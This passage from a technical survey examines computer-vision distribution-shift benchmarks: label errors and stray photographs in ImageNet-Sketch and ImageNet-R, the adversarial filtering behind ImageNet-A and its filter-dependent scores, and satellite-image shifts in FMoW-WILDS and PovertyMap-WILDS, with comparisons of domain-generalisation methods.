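A smaller gap is an improvement only if the error on the shifted images has fallen. With DeepAugment and AugMix, the gap fell by 10.8 points, and 10.7 of those points came from lower error on renditions.

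### Renditions in 2026

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabels all of ImageNet's validation images and identifies 410 renditions among those with a single correct label. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, fell from 88.8% on all single-label images to 79.0% on the renditions. SigLIP2, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, fell from 89.1% to 84.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 77.9% to 75.6%.

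With only 410 images, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain GPT-5.4's drop but not EfficientNetV2's. The drops are much smaller than those on ImageNet-R, possibly because the renditions that ImageNet's annotators let through look more like photographs than a typical cartoon does.

### Duplicates, wrong labels and stray photographs

Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates from ImageNet-V2, using several measures of similarity. Wang and colleagues describe no such step for ImageNet-Sketch, and they deliberately added flipped copies of sketches. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused the sketches, they left out mirrored duplicates, some completely black images, and a "pirate ship" class that Wang and colleagues had collected wrongly. A class with 25 different sketches and their mirror images provides little more information than the 25 sketches alone,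 so its score is less precise than one based on 50 different sketches.

The size of ImageNet-Sketch is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 50,000 images, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* lists 50,889. The larger number fits the original results better, since AlexNet's 6,123 correct answers are 12.0% of 50,889 and 12.2% of 50,000.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* also estimates how many labels are wrong, using images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 agree. On the original photographs, their shared answer is wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the new labels. On the 33,120 ImageNet-Sketch images where they agree, their answer differs from the official label 13.4% of the time. If the two models are as reliable on sketches as on photographs, the excess of about 8.6 points must come from bad labels. That means at least 2,861 labels are wrong, or 5.6% of the dataset. The same calculation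 for ImageNet-R gives at least 456, or 1.5%.

The assumption is doubtful because models are less reliable on renditions, which is the point of these datasets. If two models both mistake a sketched hound for a mop, the method would treat their agreement as evidence of a bad label. It also misses bad labels on all the images where the models disagree. The estimates are therefore rough, but ImageNet-R plausibly has cleaner labels, since it went through a second round of checking and has fewer classes.

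*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a much higher rate of wrong labels in its audit of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark that draws on several datasets including ImageNet-Sketch. One annotator judged 41% of the labels to be wrong among the images that did not come from ImageNet itself. But ImageNet-Hard contains only images that CLIP failed to classify correctly in any of 324 crops, and wrong labels are much more common among such images, so the 41% is weak evidence about ImageNet-Sketch as a whole.

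Both datasets also contain ordinary photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted 1,000 images from each by hand.

| Dataset | Renditions | Ambiguous | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 937 | 14 | 49 |
| ImageNet-R | 859 | 119 | 22 |

Photographs in a rendition test set raise the score of a classifier trained on photographs, because they are easier for it to classify. A model that gets 20% of sketches and 70% of photographs right would score 22.5% on a test with 5% photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made cleaned versions of ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition and five other rendition datasets. A CLIP model they trained only on photographs averaged 22.0% on the seven originals and 17.8% on the cleaned versions. Some of that difference may come from the cleaning itself, which kept only the images that their classifier labeled as renditions with the highest confidence.

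### Mixed styles and the meaning of a label

The first results for ImageNet-R give one score for all of its styles, although the styles differ from photographs in different ways. A line drawing has no colour, an oil painting may have realistic colour and shading, and an origami crane has a simplified shape. Two models with the same score could therefore be good at different styles. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's creators, describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture. That seems fair for the dataset as a whole, but the score does not measure only the use of shape.

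Pictures of toys and sculptures are different because they are often normal photographs in which only the object is unusual. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classified pictures by texture, counting those that kept fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. They still classed many as ambiguous, including tattoos with a lot of visible skin and sculptures with real objects around them. One annotator did the original sorting, so another might have reached somewhat different totals.

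The official label may also be wrong for such pictures. A plush polar bear is not a polar bear, and ImageNet's separate teddy bear class might be a better answer. Recht and colleagues replaced some shark statues when they built ImageNet-V2, but ImageNet-R was meant to include such images. Its "shark" label means that the image depicts a shark, while ImageNet's usually means that the image is a photograph of one. The difference hardly matters for a drawing, because nobody would give it another label. For a toy, however, the labelling rule has changed along with the pictures, so the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift, and a classifier that predicts "teddy bear" has not clearly failed to generalise.

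## ImageNet-Adversarial: photographs selected because a model misread them

The word "adversarial" has two meanings in this field. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to a picture's pixels, computed to make a particular network misclassify the picture. Adversarial filtering means collecting many ordinary photographs, running a classifier on them and keeping, unaltered, the ones it misclassifies. ImageNet-A is a test set built this way.

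Hardening a model against perturbations does not make it more accurate on filtered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* and found that a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on it, while an adversarially trained one scored 1.68%. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) also found that newer CLIP models hardened against perturbations scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP.

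### How the filter worked

As with ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 classes so that any confusion between them would be a bad mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod") and classes that often appear in the background of a picture ("valley"). The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled animal photographs. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.

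For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They had fine-tuned one version on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier with its other 800 outputs ignored. The team deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 photographs, about one in nine.

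Some mistakes were much more common than others, so the team then kept at most 15 images for each pair of correct and predicted classes. This cut the dragonfly images to 1,452, so the networks had mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other classes. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear images that showed only one class. They chose 80 dragonfly images and could have found hundreds more with more time. The finished dataset has 7,500 images.

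Only about one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs ended up in ImageNet-A, and ResNet-50 had at least some success with 89% of the downloads. A score of 2% on ImageNet-A therefore does not mean that a classifier fails on 98% of the photographs people post online.

### Scores and typical mistakes

DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored 2.16% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and random guessing would score 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the people tested were their own graduate students, and graduate students also picked the images.

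The methods that help on ImageNet-A differ from those that help on ImageNet-R. Style Transfer, which cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by more than five points, raised its ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.13 points. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection barely changed the ImageNet-R result but raised ImageNet-A accuracy to 11.4%. Changes to the network's design helped more. A redesigned ResNet with 152 layers reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a transformer without convolutions, reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A, and it still got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right. The images evidently share no simple feature that a model could learn from a few thousand examples.

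After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several types of mistake:

- **Background.** Networks associate a class with whatever often surrounds it, so wood suggests a nail, snow suggests a shovel, and a hummingbird feeder suggests a hummingbird.
- **Colour and texture.** In one example, a network labelled an image "banana" with high confidence but classified it correctly once the colours had changed.
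- **Overgeneralised shapes.** Thin lines radiating from a point suggest a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), and digital clocks get mixed up with keyboards and calculators.

Predictions could also be unstable. Classifiers labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how often each type of mistake occurs, so these examples do not show which type matters most.

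### A score relative to the filter

The main objection to ImageNet-A is that its scores depend on which model did the filtering. If f is the filtering model and g is another model, then, leaving aside the confidence limit and the choice by hand, g's score is

P(g is right | f is wrong) = P(g is right and f is wrong) / P(f is wrong).

Suppose two models, f and g, each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. On the 100 photographs that f gets wrong, f scores 0% by construction, while g could score anywhere from 0%, if it gets the same 100 wrong, to 100%, if it gets them all right. If g were used to select the photographs instead, g would score 0%, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

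*ImageNet-Hard* is a real example. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built this benchmark from 10,980 images that one version of CLIP could not classify, then tested that version alongside older networks. The figures below are top-1 accuracies in percent.

| Test set | Filtering model | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 56.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 71.3 |
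| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 1.9 |

In both filtered tests, the model used to filter the images scores lowest, below even AlexNet from 2012. Closely related models also score poorly. On ImageNet-Hard, a version of the CLIP filtering model that takes larger images scored only 2.0%.

Language test sets have the same problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four of them using each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models tested, but the ranking of those models changed with the choice of filter. A model scored especially poorly when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. Some of the ranking changes may be due to chance, because small differences can reorder models that all score near the level of guessing.

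ImageNet-A is still informative about models other than ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 could have scored well if its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, but it did not. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the networks of the time had the same weaknesses, which seems right. But the score is a poor way to compare ResNet-50 with other models, or to measure how much harder ImageNet-A is than an unfiltered test set.

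### The bend in the accuracy plot

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On most natural shifts, the models in such a plot fall close to a single line. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs score near chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNet-V2.

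Filtering would produce such a bend even if the photographs were not unusually difficult. Suppose ResNet-50 gets 10% of ordinary photographs wrong, and a better model corrects a tenth of those errors without making new ones. The better model gains one percentage point on the ordinary test but ten on a test made up only of ResNet-50's errors. A weaker model tends to miss the same photographs as ResNet-50, so it stays near zero on that test.

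Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts. Accuracy initially drops far more on filtered datasets than on unfiltered ones, but later models recover quickly, while progress on unfiltered shifts is slow. They cite a similar case in language. When researchers released Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

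A very low score on a newly filtered benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the task will stay difficult. CLIP's 71% on ImageNet-A is consistent with this, although its web-scale training data may also have helped.

### Wrong labels among the hard images

A filter that keeps the photographs a model gets wrong also keeps mislabelled ones, because a model that names a mislabelled photograph correctly is counted as wrong. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had shown something else, nearly all of those 814 would have passed the filter and made up about 9% of the 8,925 left. Phang and colleagues found a related effect in their language tests, where filtering tended to keep examples that human annotators disagreed about. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are still wrong after cleaning.

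The manual check seems to have kept this problem small in ImageNet-A. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers review the 7,500 images and removed only 127, either because they showed objects from several classes or because the volunteers could not recognise the object even when they knew the label. One was labelled "ambulance" but showed no ambulance, and another showed a pug next to a Rottweiler. By comparison, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* judges about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels to be wrong, and argues that ImageNet's problems carry over to test sets that reuse its classes, including ImageNet-A. The volunteers applied a looser standard than a full relabelling would, so 127 is probably an underestimate.

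### Backgrounds, small objects and zoom

Li and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty comes from the object's surroundings. Objects in ImageNet-A photographs often appear smaller than those in ImageNet and have more cluttered or unusual backgrounds, as with a stingray lying on the shore. The researchers used heatmaps to highlight the regions of 100 images that most influenced a network's predictions. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

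They then had the volunteers crop each image to its object, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Because cropping also enlarges the object, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the cropped objects at roughly their original size, and accuracy was 16.9%. On these figures, about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. ResNet-50 may have improved partly because the filter had selected images that ResNet-50 misclassified in their original framing. But the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, which was not used for filtering, also rose, from 5.9% to 34.8%.

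To test what remained, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 images. They dropped images in which the object was extremely small and those that ResNet-50 could classify after cropping. They cropped the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as is typical for its class in ImageNet. The best model they tested scored 49.6%, up from 35.5% on the uncropped versions of the same images. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Backgrounds therefore explain part of the difficulty, but the best model still trails people by nearly 30 points. The exact size of this gap again depends on the filter, because the images were filtered with ResNet-50 a second time.

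Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre of each ImageNet-A image raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They also made 324 crops of every image, using 36 sizes at nine positions, and counted the image as solved if the network classified any crop correctly. ResNet-50 solved 66.7% of ImageNet-A this way, but 324 different guesses would always include the right answer because there are only 200 classes. A test using only the 36 most useful crops is more informative. ResNet-50 solved 55.7% of the images in that test, compared with 18% for 36 different random guesses, though the researchers chose those crops after seeing which ones worked.

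Models solved up to 25 points more of ImageNet-A with crops centred on the middle of the image than with crops centred elsewhere, while on ImageNet the difference was only a few points. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre rather than by getting better at recognising unusual objects. Zooming in did not help CLIP, which seems to need some background.

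These studies use photographs in which the object's size, position and background vary together. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) separates these factors by cutting objects out of ImageNet images and pasting them onto other backgrounds at chosen sizes and positions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on normal ImageNet images.

| Object's share of the image | Centre, original background | Corner, original background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
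|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Moving the object to a corner lowers accuracy by at most about six points, far less than shrinking it or changing its background does. With the smallest objects on random backgrounds, a transformer pretrained as part of CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet did slightly worse than this ResNet-50, scoring 7.2% in the centre and 5.6% in the corner. The pasted images look artificial, and shrinking an object also removes detail, so the numbers do not apply directly to real photographs. But they suggest that the centre matters in ImageNet-A mainly because the small objects are there.

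## FMoW-WILDS and PovertyMap-WILDS: satellite images from later years and other countries

Governments and aid agencies already use maps that models produce from satellite images. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, list Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi among the countries where such maps have been used to help decide which areas receive social assistance. A model for this purpose has to work on recent images, often from places where nobody has collected labels.

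Koh and colleagues built WILDS around problems of this kind. They worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that arise when models are used in practice, and they kept a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop in the performance of a model trained in the standard way. The training data also had to come from several domains, with each example labeled by domain, so that a training method might learn from the differences between domains what is likely to change next. Each dataset has fixed training, validation and test sets, so results from different laboratories are comparable.

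WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues left out shifts that models handled well. They examined but excluded cases such as driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users.

### Land use in later years

FMoW-WILDS is a subset of Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. Each image shows a place with one of 62 uses, such as a shopping mall, a road bridge or a school. The labels combine map data with the judgements of online annotators. The originals can be thousands of pixels wide, but Koh and colleagues shrank them to 224 × 224 colour pixels, which makes training cheaper and loses some detail. They split the images by year:

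| Set | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2012 | 76,863 |
| ID validation | 2002–2012 | 11,483 |
| ID test | 2002–2012 | 11,327 |
| OOD validation | 2013–2015 | 19,915 |
| OOD test | 2016–2017 | 22,108 |

All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every set, so only the years are new domains. Worst-region accuracy on the OOD test set is the accuracy on later images from the region where the model does worst, so it reflects both the change of years and the disparity between regions.

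For the baseline, Koh and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 already pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), meaning ordinary training that minimises the average loss and ignores domain labels. Its average accuracy was 59.7% on the earlier years and 53.0% on the later ones. On images from 2017 alone, the year furthest from the training data, it was 48.1%. The regional accuracies, in percent, show that most regions lost only a few points:

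| Region | ID test (before 2013) | OOD test (2016 onwards) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

Worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% on images from before 2013 to 32.3% on later images, but the worst region changed. On the earlier images, accuracy was lowest in Europe and Asia, and Africa was one of the best regions. The later score of 32.3%, for Africa, therefore comes from the combination of region and time rather than a general difficulty with African images.

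### Why accuracy collapses in Africa

Label shift, which Koh and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation, can't be enough by itself. If Africa had the same unusual mix of buildings before 2013, that mix should have lowered the model's accuracy then too. They found no large change in the mix of labels over time, but they looked at the dataset as a whole, and Africa supplies so few of the images that they could have missed a change there.

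A shortage of training data is another possible explanation, because Africa and Oceania have the fewest images and lost the most accuracy. But Oceania has even fewer training images than Africa and was still the most accurate region in the later years. Koh and colleagues think buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while African infrastructure is more distinctive and may have changed faster between 2002 and 2018. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

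New satellites, such as WorldView-3, which began operating in 2014, could also have changed how the images look. Koh and colleagues found no sudden fall in accuracy when WorldView-3 images arrived. Accuracy declined gradually over the years, which fits slow changes on the ground better than a change of camera.

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 onwards, keeping the total the same. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Since the network does much better after training on some images from the same period, the later images are not simply too hard for it. Recent labels reduced the regional disparity, but accuracy in the worst region was still almost nine points below the average.

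### Household wealth in other countries

PovertyMap-WILDS covers 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods in 23 African countries, with surveys from 2009 to 2016. Each image has eight channels instead of the usual three. Seven come from Landsat, which records infrared as well as visible light, and the eighth shows how bright the area is at night. Removing the night-light channel lowered the overall correlation in new countries by 0.04 and the rural correlation by 0.06.

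The target is the asset wealth index, which is the first principal component of the households' survey answers, or the weighted sum that captures the most variation between households. An asset index needs no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates, and researchers generally consider it a steadier measure of long-term wealth than spending.

The labels are somewhat noisy because the survey organisers randomly move each location, by up to 2 kilometres in urban areas and up to 10 in rural ones, to protect respondents' privacy. Each pixel covers 30 metres and an image is about 6.7 kilometres across, so a rural village will occasionally lie outside the image paired with it.

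PovertyMap-WILDS is too small for a single test set to be reliable, so Koh and colleagues split the countries into training, tuning and test sets in five different ways, called folds. The reported score is the average over the folds. The standard deviation across folds is fairly large, partly because some groups of countries are harder than others.

The same feature in a satellite image can indicate different things in different countries. Koh and colleagues cite a study of Kenya and Uganda that used metal roofs as a sign of wealth and thatch as a sign of poverty. In another country, metal roofs might belong to poorer households. A model that had learned to associate metal roofs with wealth would then be wrong even if it recognised every roof correctly. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the relationship between image and label changes.

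### What a correlation can hide

If village i has surveyed wealth yᵢ and predicted wealth pᵢ, and ȳ and p̄ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

The numerator is large when villages that are wealthier than average also have higher predictions than average. Adding a constant to every prediction, or doubling them all, leaves r unchanged. A model can therefore reach r = 1 while overstating the wealth of every village. It would still rank the villages correctly, but it would underestimate how poor they are.

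A more serious problem is that urban areas are usually wealthier than rural ones. Suppose four rural villages have wealth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 3, 1, 4 and 2. Four urban neighbourhoods have wealth 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the model predicts 9, 7, 10 and 8. The correlation within each group is zero, so the model cannot tell a poor village from a less poor one. But the correlation over all eight places is r = 72/82 = 0.88, which comes entirely from the gap between urban and rural places. The PovertyMap-WILDS metric would score this model zero, because it takes the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

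The ResNet-18 baseline shows a milder form of the same pattern. The last column gives the results for a model that Koh and colleagues trained on the same number of images, drawn from all the countries, including the test countries.

| Places | Countries seen in training | New countries | New countries, after training on all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
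| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth barely falls when the model is tested on new countries, but within rural areas it falls from 0.57 to 0.46. At 0.46, a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in wealth (0.46² ≈ 0.21). As with land use, some labels from the test domains are enough to recover most of the lost performance, but poverty maps are most useful where no such labels exist.

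### Algorithms that use domain labels

Since WILDS records the domain of every training example, a training algorithm can use that information to prepare for new domains. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three algorithms that do so:

- **CORAL** adds a penalty when the network's features have different means or covariances in different domains. The idea is that a classifier will work in a new domain if its features look alike everywhere.
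- **Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. A feature that is a good clue in one country and a poor one in another should fail this test.
- **Group DRO**, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on the worst training domain instead of the average loss.

None of them beat ERM on the later years or the new countries. FMoW-WILDS scores are in percent, and PovertyMap-WILDS scores are correlations.

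| Algorithm | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap, overall | PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 | 32.3 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 50.5 | 31.7 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 50.8 | 30.0 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 30.8 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs or folds, so the results are better evidence that the algorithms failed to help than that they did harm. Koh and colleagues tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, and the weakest setting they tried worked best for both. Weakening the penalty brings either method closer to ERM.

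The comparison is also limited because the domains used in training were not the groups used in the metrics. Group DRO minimized the loss on the worst year in FMoW-WILDS and the worst country in PovertyMap-WILDS, while the metrics depend on the worst region and on the lower of the urban and rural correlations. On another WILDS dataset, where the task is to detect toxic comments and some demographic groups are rare, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. It can evidently help when the group with the worst results is identified in the training data.

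### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion on more conventional datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test framework, DomainBed, covers seven image collections, including PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM, one of the nine, did as well as the best published methods when they implemented it carefully. On PACS, for example, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they found.

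Part of that 1.2-point lead probably exists because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned ResNet-50 and used several kinds of data augmentation, whereas most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. Comparing algorithms within DomainBed is fairer because each gets the same network and the same number of tuning attempts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that published gains may reflect how researchers choose between versions of a model. In ordinary machine learning, developers pick the version that does best on held-out data from the same source as the test. Domain generalisation has no such data, and many researchers did not report how they chose. Some may have picked the version with the highest test score, which would make an algorithm with many adjustable settings look better than it is. They conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

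WILDS addresses this with an OOD validation set, such as the satellite images from 2013 to 2015. Researchers can use it to choose the model that performs best under a moderate shift in time, without looking at the test years. However, the validation years are closer to the training data than the test years are. The baseline's worst-region accuracy was 48.9% on the OOD validation set, nearly 17 points higher than on the test set, so a model chosen for its accuracy on images from 2014 may do poorly on images from 2017.

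### Why the practical form of IRM can fail

IRM is a plausible idea, and its failure has a partly mathematical explanation. The original version requires the final classifier to be optimal in every domain, which is very hard to compute. The usual substitute, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output f by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

Σ [L_d(f) + λ (∂L_d(w·f)/∂w)²],

where the sum runs over the training domains, L_d is the loss in domain d, the derivative is taken at w = 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is not zero in some domain, then making all the outputs a little larger or smaller would reduce the loss there, so the classifier was not optimal for that domain.

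Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small example to show why this check is too weak. A model must predict a label of +1 or −1 from two clues. The first is right 90% of the time in both training domains, while the second is right 89% of the time in one and 60% in the other. A model that will face new domains should use only the first clue, since nobody knows how reliable the second will be there. But a predictor that uses both clues can also make all the derivatives zero, and its average loss is lower, so training with IRMv1 favors it. Earlier work they cite proves that such failures can persist even with unlimited domains and data.

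Choosing λ is also difficult. If it is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the network fails to learn useful patterns. Chen and colleagues add a third term, the variance of the loss across domains, and adjust the weights of the terms during training. They report strong results on six WILDS datasets. Their analysis suggests that IRM's poor scores in the WILDS baselines are evidence against its common approximation more than against the idea of invariance.

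### Unlabelled images from the test years and countries

Labels for satellite images are expensive, but the images are available for the whole world. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data (images, text or molecules, depending on the task) to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged. This update, WILDS 2.0, has 340,469 unlabelled images for FMoW-WILDS and 261,396 for PovertyMap-WILDS. Many come from the test years or countries, but none are in the test sets. When models train on such images, the task is no longer strict domain generalisation, and Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers to state which unlabelled data they used.

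Researchers have tried several ways of using the unlabelled images. FixMatch and Noisy Student both train a network on its own predictions. In Noisy Student, a "teacher" network first finishes training on the labelled images and then labels the rest. A "student" network trains on both sets, with strong distortions applied to the images, and becomes the next teacher. FixMatch makes new predictions at every training step, starting when the network is still inaccurate. SwAV pretrains the network without labels, teaching it to put differently distorted copies of an image in the same cluster. CORAL can also use unlabelled images, by making their features resemble those of the labelled ones.

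| Method | FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no unlabelled images | 34.8 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 34.1 | 0.36 |
| FixMatch | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | 0.42 |
| SwAV pretraining | 36.3 | 0.45 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra images | 58.7 | not tested |

The ERM scores are slightly higher than in the original WILDS study, so the methods are best compared within this table. On FMoW-WILDS, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points and SwAV 1.5. Training on the same extra images with their true labels gained 23.9 points. That model had more than three times as many labelled images as the baseline, so some of its gain came from the larger amount of data. Even so, a standard network can reach nearly 59% in the worst region, and self-training with Noisy Student achieved only about an eighth of the gain from true labels.

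All the methods did worse than ERM on PovertyMap-WILDS. Sagawa and colleagues note that most were designed for sorting colour photographs into classes. In PovertyMap-WILDS the target is a number and the images have extra channels, so techniques based on guessed classes do not apply directly. That does not explain the result for SwAV, which learns from images without reference to the final task. The implementations seem sound, because all except CORAL beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, but those gains evidently did not carry over to satellite images.

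### Urban and rural bias within a country

The weakness within rural areas also appears when a model is trained and tested in the same country. Aiken and colleagues studied ten countries on four continents, including Nigeria, India and the United States, and trained a separate model for each. They randomly assigned three quarters of each country's regions to training and the rest to testing.

They used the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of regions by predicted wealth with their true ranking. It was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural ones. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was well below the national figure. Predictions were better in rural areas in seven countries and better in urban areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States. This supports the PovertyMap-WILDS rule of taking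 the lower of the two scores instead of always reporting the rural one.

Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. Outside India and the United States, the correlation between wealth and whether a region is urban is between 0.51 and 0.77.

Aiken and colleagues then simulated aid programmes that use the predictions to select the poorest 20% of regions. Nationwide programmes chose the right regions 54 to 71% of the time, depending on the country. The range was 46 to 65% for programmes limited to urban areas and 38 to 73% for those limited to rural areas.

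The errors also favoured urban areas in some countries and rural areas in others. Predictions tend to lie closer to the average than the true values, so poor rural regions look wealthier than they are and miss out on aid. In eight of the countries, the simulated programmes gave rural areas a share 1 to 5 percentage points too small. But a model that treats buildings and roads as signs of wealth will also overlook poor people in cities. This second effect seems to have been stronger in the Philippines and the United States, where the rural share was 2 to 3 points too large.

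One simple correction is to set separate thresholds for urban and rural regions, so that each group receives the share of aid estimated from the training data. This brought the allocations close to the correct ones, but only when the researchers knew which regions were officially urban. When they predicted this from satellite images too, the correction no longer helped. Another correction, which shifts the average prediction for each group to its true average, made the errors worse in the Philippines and the United States, because it moves aid towards rural areas everywhere.

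### Earth-observation foundation models

The WILDS scores above date from 2020 and 2021 and come from small networks, so they are baselines rather than upper limits for the models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have since used FMoW-WILDS to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP. Developers now also build Earth-observation foundation models, which are pretrained on large archives of satellite images and then adapted to many tasks.

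The SwAV experiment tried the same approach on a small scale, and it helped with land use but not with poverty. Sagawa and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which unlabelled satellite images improved predictions of land cover and crops in new places. Pretraining on far more images should make a network less sensitive to unfamiliar sensors, landscapes and building styles. It is less likely to solve the metal-roof problem, because images alone do not show which households in a new country are poor.

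High accuracy within a country is weak evidence that such pretraining has worked. Aiken and colleagues obtained their national correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 by fitting a simple linear model to features from an untrained network with random weights, so a foundation model that reaches 0.8 on the same kind of test may have added very little. Recognising cities does much less to raise the rural correlation in countries without training labels, or the accuracy on recent African images.

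## How the size of a distribution shift is measured

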